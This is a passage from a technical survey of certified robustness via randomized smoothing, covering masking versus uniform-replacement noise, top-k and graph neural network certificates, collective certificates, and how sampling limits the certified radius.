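*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* compares uniform replacement with masking, holding p, β and τ fixed. The certified radius under uniform replacement is at least as large as under masking when β is at most 1 − 1/K, i.e. when a feature is at least as likely to keep its original value as to take any other particular value.

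The proof shows how to turn masking into uniform replacement. In the DNA example, with β = 0.3 and four letters, masking hides each letter with probability 0.3. The next step fills every gap with a random letter from all four, and also overwrites each visible letter with a random one with probability 1/7. Each position then holds each of the three wrong letters with probability (0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.1 and the original letter with probability 0.7, exactly as in uniform replacement.

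This second step doesn't require knowing the original sequence. Any classifier of randomly replaced copies can therefore also classify masked copies by first filling and overwriting them, and its label probabilities at the clean and perturbed inputs stay the same. The masking certificate is a minimum over all these classifiers and others that use the gaps, so it can't be higher than the replacement certificate. Rounding Gaussian noise to bits strengthened the Gaussian certificate for the same reason.

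The next table gives the label probability that p must exceed at β = 0.8, rounded up where necessary. The larger K is the vocabulary size of a language model.

| Changes r | Masking | Uniform replacement, K = 256 | Uniform replacement, K = 50,257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 4 | Impossible | 0.995 | 0.99998 |

As K grows, the two certificates converge for every p below 1. With many possible values, random noise almost never produces the one the adversary chose, so a classifier with a hidden trigger can keep a label probability very close to 1, almost as if the noise had masked the features. At K = 50,257, four changes can still be certified in principle, but only if the base classifier errs on fewer than about one in 39,000 noisy copies. Sampling 100,000 copies cannot establish an error rate that low at 99.9%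 confidence, even with no errors.

The advantage is therefore small in practice when K is large. In the paper's calculations for a vocabulary of 50,257, at two noise levels and six values of p, the two radii differed in only one of the twelve cases. At β = 0.25 and p = 0.93754, uniform replacement certified two changes and masking certified one. That value of p is just below the masking threshold for two changes, about 0.93755.

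The condition on β is also necessary for some inputs. For bits, it means β can be at most one half. At β = 0.8, each bit is more likely to be flipped than kept, and the resulting copy contains as much information about the original as one made at β = 0.2. Certifying against one flip with this noise requires a label probability above 0.875, while masking at β = 0.8 requires one above only 0.7.

### Why masking can still win

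The theorem compares certificates at the same p, but a base classifier rarely reaches the same p under both kinds of noise. Masking gives both the worst-case classifier and the actual one more information than random replacement does. The actual classifier can use this information to recognise the input, so it may keep a high label probability under heavier noise, where each changed feature can lower that probability by less.

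Suppose we want to certify eight changes to a black-and-white digit of 784 pixels. If the noise flips each pixel with probability 0.4, p must exceed 0.868. If it hides all but 45 pixels, p must exceed 0.878. The two certificates therefore require nearly the same accuracy, but the classifier's task is quite different. The flipped image has about 314 wrong pixels scattered among 470 right ones. If every pixel were equally likely to be black or white, the whole flipped image would carry about 23 bits of information about the original, while the 45 visible pixels would carry 45 bits.

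Levine and Feizi made a similar calculation for ImageNet, treating each of the 150,528 colour values as a feature. Uniform replacement at β = 0.9 certifies one change when p exceeds 0.596. At the same p, masking can certify one change while showing 14,521 values, slightly fewer than the 15,053 that replacement leaves intact on average. Yet the masked image carries 116,168 bits of information about the original, and the randomly altered one about 50,590. The exact ratio is only illustrative, because the calculation assumes that all colour values are equally likely and independent, which is not true of photographs. The comparison still shows that knowing which values are missing can add information even when slightly fewer original values survive.

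How hidden pixels are encoded matters less than whether the network can detect them. Levine and Feizi gave the network a second copy of each colour channel with the values inverted, so a pixel of brightness s became the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel became (0, 0), which no real colour can produce. When they instead filled hidden pixels with the average grey of the training images, the median radius fell only from 8 to 7 on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by about half a point on each. Average grey is uncommon in these images, so the network could still distinguish hidden pixels from visible ones.

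Masking helps less when the noise is light. In tests of language-model safety filters at β = 0.1, the average lower estimate of p was 0.951 with masking and 0.945 with uniform replacement, and the mean certified radii were 1.64 and 1.63. A random word often looks out of place in an otherwise intact sentence, so marking the gaps explicitly probably adds little. Masking is the better choice for images with a threshold of one half, because certifying several pixels requires heavy noise. If an application can tolerate only light noise at that threshold, masking certifies nothing, but uniform replacement can still work.

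### Certifying a short list of labels

An image-search service may return several labels instead of one. It then needs a guarantee that the correct label stays on the list, which is easier to give than one that it stays in first place. Jia and colleagues derived this kind of guarantee for masking that leaves a fixed number of pixels visible.

Suppose the service returns the three most probable labels. The correct label has label probability 0.50 at the clean image, and its strongest rivals have 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Let the attack affect at most Δ = 0.25 of the masked copies. At worst, the correct label falls to 0.25 and one rival rises to 0.45, so the correct label could lose first place. But to push it off the list, the attack would have to raise all three rivals to at least 0.25, which takes 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40 of additional probability. The base classifier gives each masked copy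 just one label, so the attack can add at most 0.25 across all three rivals, and the correct label stays on the list.

For a list of m labels, write $q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_m$ for the label probabilities of the m strongest rivals. The correct label stays on the list if

$$p - \Delta > \min_{1 \le t \le m}\ \frac{q_1 + \dots + q_t + \Delta}{t}.$$

The right-hand side limits how high an adversary can raise the probability of the weakest of the m rivals. The adversary can add at most Δ to the combined probability of the t weakest rivals, and the lowest of them can't exceed their average. For m = 1, the condition reduces to the ordinary condition that the leading label must still beat its strongest rival after losing Δ while the rival gains Δ.

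Jia and colleagues proved that this radius is black-box tight for a single label. For a longer list, the best possible radius is at most one pixel larger. This gap is possible because label probabilities under this noise are multiples of $1/\binom{d}{k}$, so a set of masked copies with exactly the required probability may not exist. On ImageNet with five changed pixels, masking certified that the correct label stayed among the top three for 69.2% of test images, compared with 9.0% for Gaussian smoothing, their baseline for lists. For a single label, masking certified 60.8%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at five pixels rose from 63.6% with one label to 78.0% with three.

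### Fixed partitions and other successors

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the sampling that random masks require by dividing the features into fixed groups that do not overlap. They train a separate model on each group and predict the label with the most votes. Since each feature belongs to only one group, changing it can alter at most one vote. If 45 of 60 models vote for one label and 10 for the runner-up, the lead is 35 votes. Each altered vote can reduce the lead by at most two, so changing up to 17 features cannot change the predicted label.

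This certificate involves no sampling error, and it also covers changes to the training data. An adversary who controls one sensor in a network may falsify its readings in every training example as well as in the input to be classified. Only one model uses that sensor, so the adversary can change at most one vote. Randomized smoothing of an already trained classifier gives no such protection. However, fixed partitions require training a set of new models.

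Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with masking, for which they used Jia and colleagues' improved certificate. Their method raised the median guarantee from 10 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 10 to 12 on MNIST. On two tabular datasets, it raised the median from one feature to four for Weather and from one to three for Ames. It was also up to 3,000 times faster, because it runs each model once, while masking can require 100,000 runs for one prediction.

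Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, use a geometric classifier, Box-NN, instead of voting. Box-NN assigns labels to boxes in the space of images, and each box specifies a permitted range for every pixel. The Hamming distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted ranges, so one can certify a prediction by counting those pixels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images, Box-NN obtained better certificates than the voting methods over a wide range of radii.

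## How can the noise respect sparse data such as graphs?

Uniform replacement on bits flips zeros and ones with the same probability. A classifier can still recognize a handwritten digit under this noise, but the noise ruins a graph because nearly all of its features are zero. The citation network Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, about 0.2% of all possible pairs, so the average paper has about six links. If the noise flips 1% of all pairs, the average paper keeps nearly all its real links but gains about 28 random ones. Even this much noise certifies very little, since at β = 0.01 the label probability must exceed 0.995 to certify one changed link and 0.99995 to certify two.

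The text of the papers has the same problem. Cora-ML uses 2,879 bits per paper to record which words from a fixed vocabulary appear in its abstract, and only about 51 of these bits are 1. Randomly flipping 10% of all the bits removes about five real words and adds about 283 false ones.

### Two rates and two budgets

Bojchevski and colleagues used noise that turns a one into a zero with probability $\beta_-$ and a zero into a one with a separate probability $\beta_+$. With $\beta_- = 0.6$ and $\beta_+ = 0.01$, a noisy copy of a Cora-ML abstract keeps about 20 of its 51 words and gains about 28 words that were not in the original.

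The adversary also has two budgets, at most $r_a$ additions (0 to 1) and at most $r_d$ deletions (1 to 0). This suits cases where one kind of change is easier than the other. For example, the owner of a fake account can follow thousands of people but can't easily make real users unfollow each other. To certify an ordinary Hamming ball of radius $r$, one checks every split with $r_a + r_d = r$.

As with equal rates, the undisputed bits don't affect the likelihood ratio. Of the disputed bits, $r_a$ are 0 in the clean input and flip with probability $\beta_+$, while $r_d$ are 1 and flip with probability $\beta_-$. The number q of disputed bits that flip therefore follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials whose success probabilities may differ.

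It may seem that the ratio should depend on which bits flipped. At an added bit, the factor is $(1-\beta_+)/\beta_-$ if the noisy copy shows 0 and $\beta_+/(1-\beta_-)$ if it shows 1. At a deleted bit, it is $(1-\beta_-)/\beta_+$ if the copy shows 1 and $\beta_-/(1-\beta_+)$ if it shows 0. But in both cases, a flip away from the clean value multiplies the ratio by the same number,

$$c = \frac{\beta_+\beta_-}{(1-\beta_+)(1-\beta_-)},$$

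so only the total number of flips matters:

$$\eta_q = \left(\frac{1-\beta_+}{\beta_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-\beta_-}{\beta_+}\right)^{r_d} c^{\,q}.$$

There are $r_a + r_d + 1$ regions. If $\beta_+ + \beta_-$ is below 1, then $c$ is below 1 and the ratio falls with every flip, so the regions again need no sorting. If $\beta_+ + \beta_-$ equals 1, every ratio is 1.

Suppose the adversary adds one word and deletes another, with $\beta_- = 0.6$ and $\beta_+ = 0.01$.

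| Flips q | Clean mass | Perturbed mass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 1/66 |

The middle region contains copies with neither word (mass 0.594) and copies with both (mass 0.004), because each kind is equally likely under the two inputs. Certifying this pair of changes requires a label probability above 0.890.

The next table compares the approximate thresholds for one kind of change at a time with those for equal rates.

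| Changes | Equal rates, β = 0.1 | Deletions, $\beta_-$ = 0.6, $\beta_+$ = 0.01 | Additions, same rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.697 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.816 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.9993 | 0.889 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.99992 | 0.933 | 0.99945 |

Each further deletion reduces the permitted error rate by only 39%, whereas at equal rates of 0.1 each further change divides it by nine. Additions are less favourable than deletions. One addition is easy to certify because the noise removes the added word from more than half (60%) of the perturbed copies. With two additions, the noise removes both words from only 36% of the copies. The worst classifier can then make most of its errors on copies that still contain an added word, which the noise rarely produces from the clean input.

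### Noise that only deletes

Setting $\beta_+ = 0$ leaves three regions of noisy copies. Only the clean input can produce copies that contain at least one of the $r_d$ bits the perturbation deletes, and it does so with probability $1-\beta_-^{r_d}$. Only the perturbed input can produce copies that contain at least one of the $r_a$ added bits, and it does so with probability $1-\beta_-^{r_a}$. Either input can produce copies that contain none of these bits, the clean one with probability $\beta_-^{r_d}$ and the perturbed one with probability $\beta_-^{r_a}$.

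The worst classifier accepts the first region at no cost and takes the rest of its clean mass from the shared region, which gives

$$\rho(p) = \beta_-^{\,r_a - r_d}\,\max\{0,\ p - (1-\beta_-^{r_d})\}.$$

If the adversary only deletes, the bound exceeds one half when $1-p$ is below $\beta_-^{r_d}/2$. At $\beta_- = 0.8$ and $p = 0.99$, the bound certifies 17 deletions. If the adversary only adds, the bound is $p\,\beta_-^{r_a}$, so at $\beta_- = 0.8$ it certifies at most three additions, even with $p = 1$.

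### Results on graph neural networks

A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node, which initially represents the node's attributes, such as the words of an abstract. Each layer combines a node's list with those of its neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages them. After two layers, the prediction for a node depends on everything within two links of it.

Bojchevski and colleagues certified a GCN against changes to the words and averaged the largest certified radius over all nodes.

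| Noise | Mean certified deletions | Mean certified additions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, β = 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Masking, one value in five visible | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| $\beta_-$ = 0.6, $\beta_+$ = 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| $\beta_-$ = 0.8, $\beta_+$ = 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| $\beta_-$ = 0.8, $\beta_+$ = 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The equal rates were set to 0.1 because higher values reduced accuracy too much. Compared with equal rates, separate rates of 0.6 and 0.01 raise the mean number of certified deletions almost fivefold and the number of certified additions by two thirds. Deletion-only noise certifies the most deletions but hardly more additions than equal rates, and the formula allows at most three additions.

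The same idea helps on black-and-white images of digits, where most pixels are also zero. Lowering $\beta_+$ from 0.2 to 0.1 while keeping $\beta_-$ at 0.2 greatly increased the number of images certified against deleted pixels and left the number certified against added pixels about the same.

Bojchevski and colleagues found that robustness to changed links was harder to certify than robustness to changed words for every network they tried. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, was the most robust to changed words, while APPNP, which spreads predictions along the links in many small steps, was the most robust to changed links. They concluded that none of the networks was really robust, especially to changed links.

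### Why added links are the hardest to certify

To hide an added link, the noise must either delete it from most noisy copies of the perturbed graph or put similar false links into many noisy copies of the clean graph. Deletion works for only a few additions, as the limit of three shows. False links can hide more additions, but a sparse graph tolerates few false links. In one experiment on Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues added each absent link with probability $\beta_+ = 0.00002$ and deleted each existing link with probability $\beta_- = 0.4$. An added link therefore appears in 60% of noisy copies of the perturbed graph and 0.002% of those of the clean graph, so under the one-half rule, certifying a single addition requires a label probability above 0.99998.

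The networks are also more vulnerable to added links than to removed ones. If a paper has six links, a network classifies it mostly from those six neighbours, and a few new links to papers on another subject can outweigh them.

Certifying deletions can still protect against an adversary who adds links. Deleting the added links recovers the original graph, so, as in the spam-filter example, a certificate around the received input can cover the original. A certificate for $r_d$ deletions covers up to $r_d$ added links. However, the published radii come from unattacked graphs, and the label probability on an attacked graph may be lower, which could make the radius smaller.

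### Changing links and words together

An adversary might change both the links of a network and the attributes of its members. Bojchevski and colleagues apply separate noise to each, so that the two can have different noise rates and budgets. Joining them into one string of bits would force them to share both. The method pairs every region for the links with every region for the attributes. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, each pair's probability mass and likelihood ratio are the products of those of its two regions. A budget of five additions and five deletions for each part gives 11 × 11 = 121 regions, which is still easy to handle, but each further group with its own rates multiplies the number again. On Cora-ML, the joint certificates were slightly weaker than those for one kind of change, and additions remained the main difficulty.

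### Choosing the nodes first

These budgets count changed bits anywhere in the graph. But an adversary often controls only a few nodes and can change much of each one, as when someone rewrites the profile of a fake account. Scholten and colleagues designed hierarchical smoothing for this case. It selects each node with probability s and adds noise only to the attributes of the selected nodes. An extra column marks the selected nodes for the base classifier.

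Suppose the adversary controls r nodes. With probability $\Delta = 1 - s^r$, the noise leaves at least one of them unselected. That node's attributes then appear unaltered and marked as such, so the copy can come from only one of the two inputs. The worst classifier accepts all such clean copies for free, as with masking. In the remaining copies the noise has selected every controlled node, so the certificate for the lower-level noise applies to those nodes alone. If $\rho_{\text{low}}$ is that certificate's bound, then

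$$\rho(p) = (1-\Delta)\,\rho_{\text{low}}\!\left(\frac{p-\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right).$$

For example, suppose s = 0.81, the noise deletes each word of a selected node with probability 0.9, and the adversary deletes 17 words from one node. Then Δ is 0.19, and a label probability of 0.95 becomes 0.938 within the remaining copies. The deletion-only formula gives a bound of 0.630 for those copies, and multiplying by 0.81 gives 0.510, just enough to certify the prediction.

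At s = 1, this is ordinary noise on every node. If the noise hides all the attributes of a selected node, the bound becomes p − Δ, which is the masking certificate. With the numbers above, the bound would be 0.76 whatever the adversary did to the node. However, the base classifier would have to work without the words of 81% of the papers, so it might not reach p = 0.95.

Scholten and colleagues compared the three kinds of noise on Cora-ML against an adversary who deletes up to 40 words from one paper. Ordinary noise preserved more accuracy without an attack, masking gave higher certified accuracy, and hierarchical smoothing achieved a better trade-off between the two accuracies than either of the other methods. They tested hierarchical smoothing only on attributes, though in principle its lower-level noise could also change links.

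### One attack on many nodes

A certificate for one node assumes that the adversary spends the whole budget on that node. Counting the nodes whose certified radius covers the budget gives a guarantee for the whole network, but it allows for a different altered graph against each node. In reality the adversary has to attack every node with the same altered graph, and changes that flip one prediction may be too far away to affect another. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) bounds the number of predictions that a single altered graph can change.

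Let $k_n$ be the smallest number of changes against which node n has no certificate, and let N(n) be the set of nodes that can influence its prediction. If the adversary makes $b_m$ attribute changes at node m and R in total, the number of lost predictions is at most

$$\max_{b,t}\ \sum_n t_n \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in N(n)} b_m \ge k_n t_n,\quad \sum_m b_m \le R,$$

where each $b_m$ is a whole number and $t_n$ is 1 if the adversary may count node n as lost and 0 otherwise.

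If 100 nodes form ten separate groups of ten, and each node's prediction depends on its whole group and has a certified radius of 6, the simple count certifies no predictions against 20 changes. But an adversary needs at least seven changes within a group to alter any prediction there. Twenty changes are enough for only two groups, so at least 80 predictions stay the same.

Solving this exactly takes too long for large graphs. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore allow fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. This can only overestimate the damage, so the guarantee remains valid. In the example, the adversary could then use the last six changes on 6/7 of a third group, and the guarantee falls from 80 predictions to 72.

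On the citation network Citeseer, the collective certificate raised the average certified radius for deleted words from 7.18 to 351.73, using a linear program that took 0.29 seconds. But the two radii correspond to different guarantees. The collective certificate guarantees how many predictions will stay the same but not which ones, so it is useful for assessing a fraud detector's overall reliability but not its prediction for a particular account.

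The method depends on distant nodes having no influence, but an adversary who can add links can bring any node within two steps of any other. N(n) then becomes the whole graph, and the advantage disappears. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) extended collective certificates to adversaries who insert new nodes along with their links. The exact problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it, so this method also relaxes it to linear programs.

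### Repairing the noisy graph

Heavy addition noise would certify robustness to many added links if the base classifier remained accurate under it. With $\beta_- = 0.6$ and $\beta_+ = 0.2$, a label probability of 0.978 is enough to certify robustness to 20 additions. But at this noise level the average Cora-ML paper gains about 560 false links, and a GCN is no more accurate than random guessing among the seven subjects.

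*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repairs each noisy graph before classifying it. It calculates the similarity of every pair of nodes from their attributes once, in advance. It then removes links between dissimilar nodes and adds links between similar ones, using the noise rates to decide how many. The repair counts as the first step of the base classifier, so the ordinary certificate still applies. The table shows certified accuracy (%) against 20 changed links for the version that learns its similarity measure. The noise was $\beta_- = 0.8$ and $\beta_+ = 0$ for deletions, and $\beta_- = 0.6$ and $\beta_+ = 0.2$ for additions.

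| Dataset | Deletions, no repair | Deletions, repaired | Additions, no repair | Additions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 51.7 | 60.8 | 14.7 | 70.9 |
| Cora-ML | 48.8 | 61.4 | 14.0 | 71.2 |
| PubMed | 58.7 | 66.2 | Out of memory | 80.0 |

These tests also used nodes that were absent during training. Earlier work usually trained on the whole graph, where a network can appear robust because it has memorised the clean graph.

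The gain for additions is very large, but the links may contribute little to it. The repair relies on the words, which this adversary can't change, and certified accuracy on Citeseer and PubMed did not fall as the number of added links grew to 20. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, point out that a network that ignores links is robust to any change in them, so a certificate for link changes is useful only if it beats that baseline. Lai and colleagues' comparison for added links doesn't include a network that ignores links.

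Their full system also discards votes in which the base classifier has low confidence. As with Gaussian noise, discarding copies can invalidate a certificate, although they state a theorem that the usual certificate remains valid under any such filter. For example, suppose the noise flips a bit with probability 0.2, the base classifier returns y exactly when the noisy bit matches its value in the clean input, and the filter keeps all of those copies and 40% of the others. At the clean input, y receives 0.80 of the remaining 0.88, or 91%, which is above the threshold of 0.875 for one flip. After an attacker flips the bit, y receives 0.20 of 0.52, or 38%, and loses. The figures in the table come from runs without the filter.

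### Voting over pieces of the graph

Other recent methods avoid random noise. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) assigns every link to one of many groups by a fixed rule, classifies the node once with each group of links, and takes a vote. Changing one link alters at most one vote, as with the fixed partitions of image features.

A newly inserted node could still affect many groups through its links. In a second version, Li and Wang split each link into two one-way links and group these by the node they start from. Each inserted node then affects at most one vote, however many links it has. Both versions certified about 70% of nodes against 200 changes, which can be any mix of links, nodes and attributes. On a network of 2.4 million Amazon products, Lai and colleagues measured 83.0% certified accuracy at 30 changed links for the first version, and 83.6% after adding their repair step.

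One defense against poisoning, in which an adversary changes the graph before training, is to split the graph into groups and train a separate network on each. Splitting a sparse graph into many groups leaves few links in each. Gosch and colleagues found that on Cora-ML the links virtually disappear beyond about 50 groups, so the networks learn mostly from attributes. They also report that an earlier certificate of this kind, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), performs worse against link changes than a network that ignores links.

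Their own method trains a first network on each group, uses its predictions to add links between nodes that probably share a label, and trains a second network on the denser graph. The groups never exchange information, so each poisoned link still affects only one vote. With 800 groups on Cora-ML, simple partitioning was less accurate than the link-free network even without an attack. The new method was more accurate than the link-free network, though by a smaller margin under attack. It can also certify against false training labels. But it assumes that linked nodes tend to share a label, and adding links takes too much time and memory on very large graphs.

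## How is the label probability measured, and how does sampling limit the radius?

Every certificate so far takes the label probability p as given. For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly, because there are too many possible noisy copies of the input. One can run the base classifier on a random sample of these copies and compute a number that is very probably below p. Using this number is safe because an underestimate of p can't create a false certificate.

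### From samples to a radius

Cohen and colleagues set out the standard procedure, and Lee and colleagues use the same sample size and confidence level for discrete noise:

1. Run the base classifier on a small sample, typically 100 noisy copies, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Draw n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the number k that receive the candidate label.
3. From k, calculate a lower bound $\underline p$ that is at most p with probability at least 99.9%.
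4. Compare $\underline p$ with the stored thresholds. The certified radius is the largest r whose threshold lies below $\underline p$. If $\underline p$ is one half or less, abstain.

The count needs a fresh sample because the leading label in any sample leads partly by chance. If the base classifier returns two labels equally often, choosing the leader and counting it on the same copies would double the chance of a false certificate. The first sample can be small because a wrong guess does little harm. A label that isn't the most probable one has a label probability of at most one half, so step 4 almost always ends in abstention.

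Step 3 uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. Write ε for the permitted failure probability, here 0.001. The bound is the value $\underline p$ at which k or more agreements among n copies would have probability exactly ε:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,\underline p^{\,i}(1-\underline p)^{n-i} = \varepsilon.$$

If the true p were lower than $\underline p$, the probability of a count of k or more would be less than one in a thousand. When k is zero, the bound is zero. Software computes $\underline p$ as the ε-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) gives the bound in this form and applies the same two-sample procedure to perceptual hashes, the fingerprints that services use to recognise known images.

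Suppose the noise flips bits with β = 0.2 and 99,300 of the 100,000 copies agree. The observed share of 0.993 exceeds the 0.99275 needed to certify four flips. But the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.99215, below the 0.99219 needed for three, so the certified radius is 2. The sampling margin is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it lowers the radius by two because the thresholds for three and four flips are nearly equal.

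### What the 99.9% covers

The stated confidence applies to each input separately. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε over the random noisy copies, the procedure either abstains or returns a label and radius that are correct for the smoothed classifier. With ε = 0.1%, a test set of 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. If every image carried the full 0.1% risk, at least one certificate would almost certainly be false.

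Dividing ε by 10,000 gives 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates hold at once. At β = 0.2, this lowers the largest radius certifiable with 100,000 copies from nine flips to seven.

Researchers usually want less than that, namely a reliable figure for the certified accuracy of the whole test set. If A is the share of m test inputs that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to radius r, then Cohen and colleagues show that, with confidence 1 − ε, the true certified accuracy is at least

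$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\left(A-\varepsilon-\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{3m}\right).$$

Most papers leave out the correction. It is about 0.15 points for the 92.1% that Lee and colleagues report on 10,000 digits at r = 1, and about one point for a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs.

The 99.9% confidence also holds only if n was fixed in advance. Someone who reruns the procedure until it returns a larger radius no longer has that confidence in the result.

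A deployed classifier also needs sampling, because it can only estimate which label is most probable under noise. For this, Cohen and colleagues use a procedure that takes less computation than certification. It returns the most frequent label if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet it abstained for 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and for 1% with 10,000. The certificate rules out a changed label but not abstention, so an adversary can still make the classifier abstain often by choosing an input near the edge of the certified ball, where the top two labels can be nearly tied.

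### The ceiling on the radius

If all n copies agree, the sum above has a single term, $\underline p^{\,n} = \varepsilon$, so the highest possible lower bound is

$$\underline p = \varepsilon^{1/n} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993.$$

Even if every sample receives the same label, the true error rate could still be as high as about 69 in a million. To find the largest certifiable radius, we assume the worst-case classifier, which makes those errors on the inputs where they do the most damage. With β = 0.2 and nine flipped pixels, the errors are distributed as follows.

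| Disputed pixels matching the perturbed image | Clean mass, millionths | Perturbed mass | Errors spent, millionths | Perturbed mass lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.5 | 0.134 |
| 8 | 18.4 | 0.302 | 18.4 | 0.302 |
| 7 | 294.9 | 0.302 | 50.1 | 0.051 |

With nine flips, the label probability at the perturbed image is at least 0.512, so the prediction is certified. With ten flips and the same error budget, this lower bound falls to 0.358. The certified radius therefore can't exceed 9, even for a base classifier that makes no errors.

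The matching Gaussian noise has σ ≈ 0.594. Its largest certifiable distance is 0.594 × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 0.594 × 3.811 ≈ 2.264. Flipping r features moves the input a distance of √r, so the Gaussian certificate covers at most five flips, because 2.264² ≈ 5.13.

The next table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes at the same confidence.

| Noisy copies | Highest possible lower bound | Largest radius, discrete | Largest radius, Gaussian |
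|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 6 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 11 | 6 |

Sampling ten times as many copies adds only two or three flips to the discrete radius. At large radii, each additional flip divides the permitted error rate by about 2.3, so the sample must grow by about the same factor.

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that this ceiling causes the sudden drop to zero at the end of many published accuracy curves. He also shows that the Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious. There are only n + 1 possible counts, so for most values of p the chance of an overestimate is below ε. He corrects this by using a random number to interpolate between neighbouring counts, much as Tocher's tests did for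 tables of counts, and proves that no valid bound is tighter. The gain is small in the example above, where the randomised bound would certify a tenth flip in about 3% of runs after a unanimous sample of 100,000. Unlike the randomness in the worst classifier, this randomness affects the reported result, so two people with identical counts could publish different radii.

### Training on noisy inputs

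The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but an ordinary network rarely has a high label probability. A network trained only on clean photographs may classify images badly when half their colour values have been replaced. Researchers therefore train the base classifier on noisy copies of the training examples, using the same kind of noise as in certification and keeping each original's correct label.

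Cohen and colleagues explain why training on noisy copies raises p. The natural goal is to maximise the average logarithm of the correct label's probability under noise. A network can't be trained on that quantity directly, because each vote is all or nothing and a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. Replacing the vote with the probability the network assigns to the correct label gives a smooth approximation. The negative of the usual training loss on noisy copies is a lower bound on this approximation, so reducing the loss raises the bound.

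In Cohen and colleagues' tests with Gaussian noise, certified accuracy also fell when the amount of noise in training differed from the amount in certification, and too little training noise seemed to be worse than too much. Lin and colleagues consider this dependence on training a serious practical weakness. Without noise training, certified accuracy drops sharply, so one usually can't certify an existing model as it is.

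### Accuracy against radius

Training can't recover information that the noise has destroyed. Lee and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each of five levels of uniform replacement. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for each number of changed colour values.

| β | No attack | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes | 5 changes | 6 changes | 7 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
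| 0.5 | 66.6 | 41.2 | 38.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 65.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 52.4 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 27.0 | 21.8 | 21.2 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| 0.9 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.0 | 10.0 |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, not from the networks. At β = 0.5, certifying three changes requires a label probability above about 0.999988, and establishing that would take about 600,000 copies that all receive the same label.

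Each increase in noise lowers accuracy on unattacked images, but its effect on certified accuracy is irregular. For two changes, certified accuracy is higher at β = 0.8 than at β = 0.6, because the required label probability is only 0.854 instead of 0.998. For three changes, certified accuracy is higher at β = 0.6. The required probability rises to 0.979 at β = 0.8, and a third of the certified images no longer qualify, while at β = 0.6 it rises only to 0.9991 and few images are lost.

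The ImageNet results that Lee and colleagues compare with Gaussian smoothing use the best β for each radius, so no single classifier achieves all of them. Choosing β = 0.8 to certify seven changes gives a certified accuracy of 44.8% at one change, compared with 53.8% for the best β at that radius.

### The cost in model calls

The standard procedure runs the base classifier about 100,000 times for each input. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card, or more than 1,500 hours for the 50,000 photographs in the validation set. Each call to a larger model needs more computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore derives approximate formulas for how much drawing fewer samples reduces the radius and accuracy.

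Many of these calls are unnecessary if one only wants to know whether an input is robust at a chosen radius. With β = 0.2, 52 copies are enough to certify one flip if they all receive the same label. However, nobody knows in advance how many copies an input will need, and checking the ordinary bound after every copy increases the chance of a false certificate.

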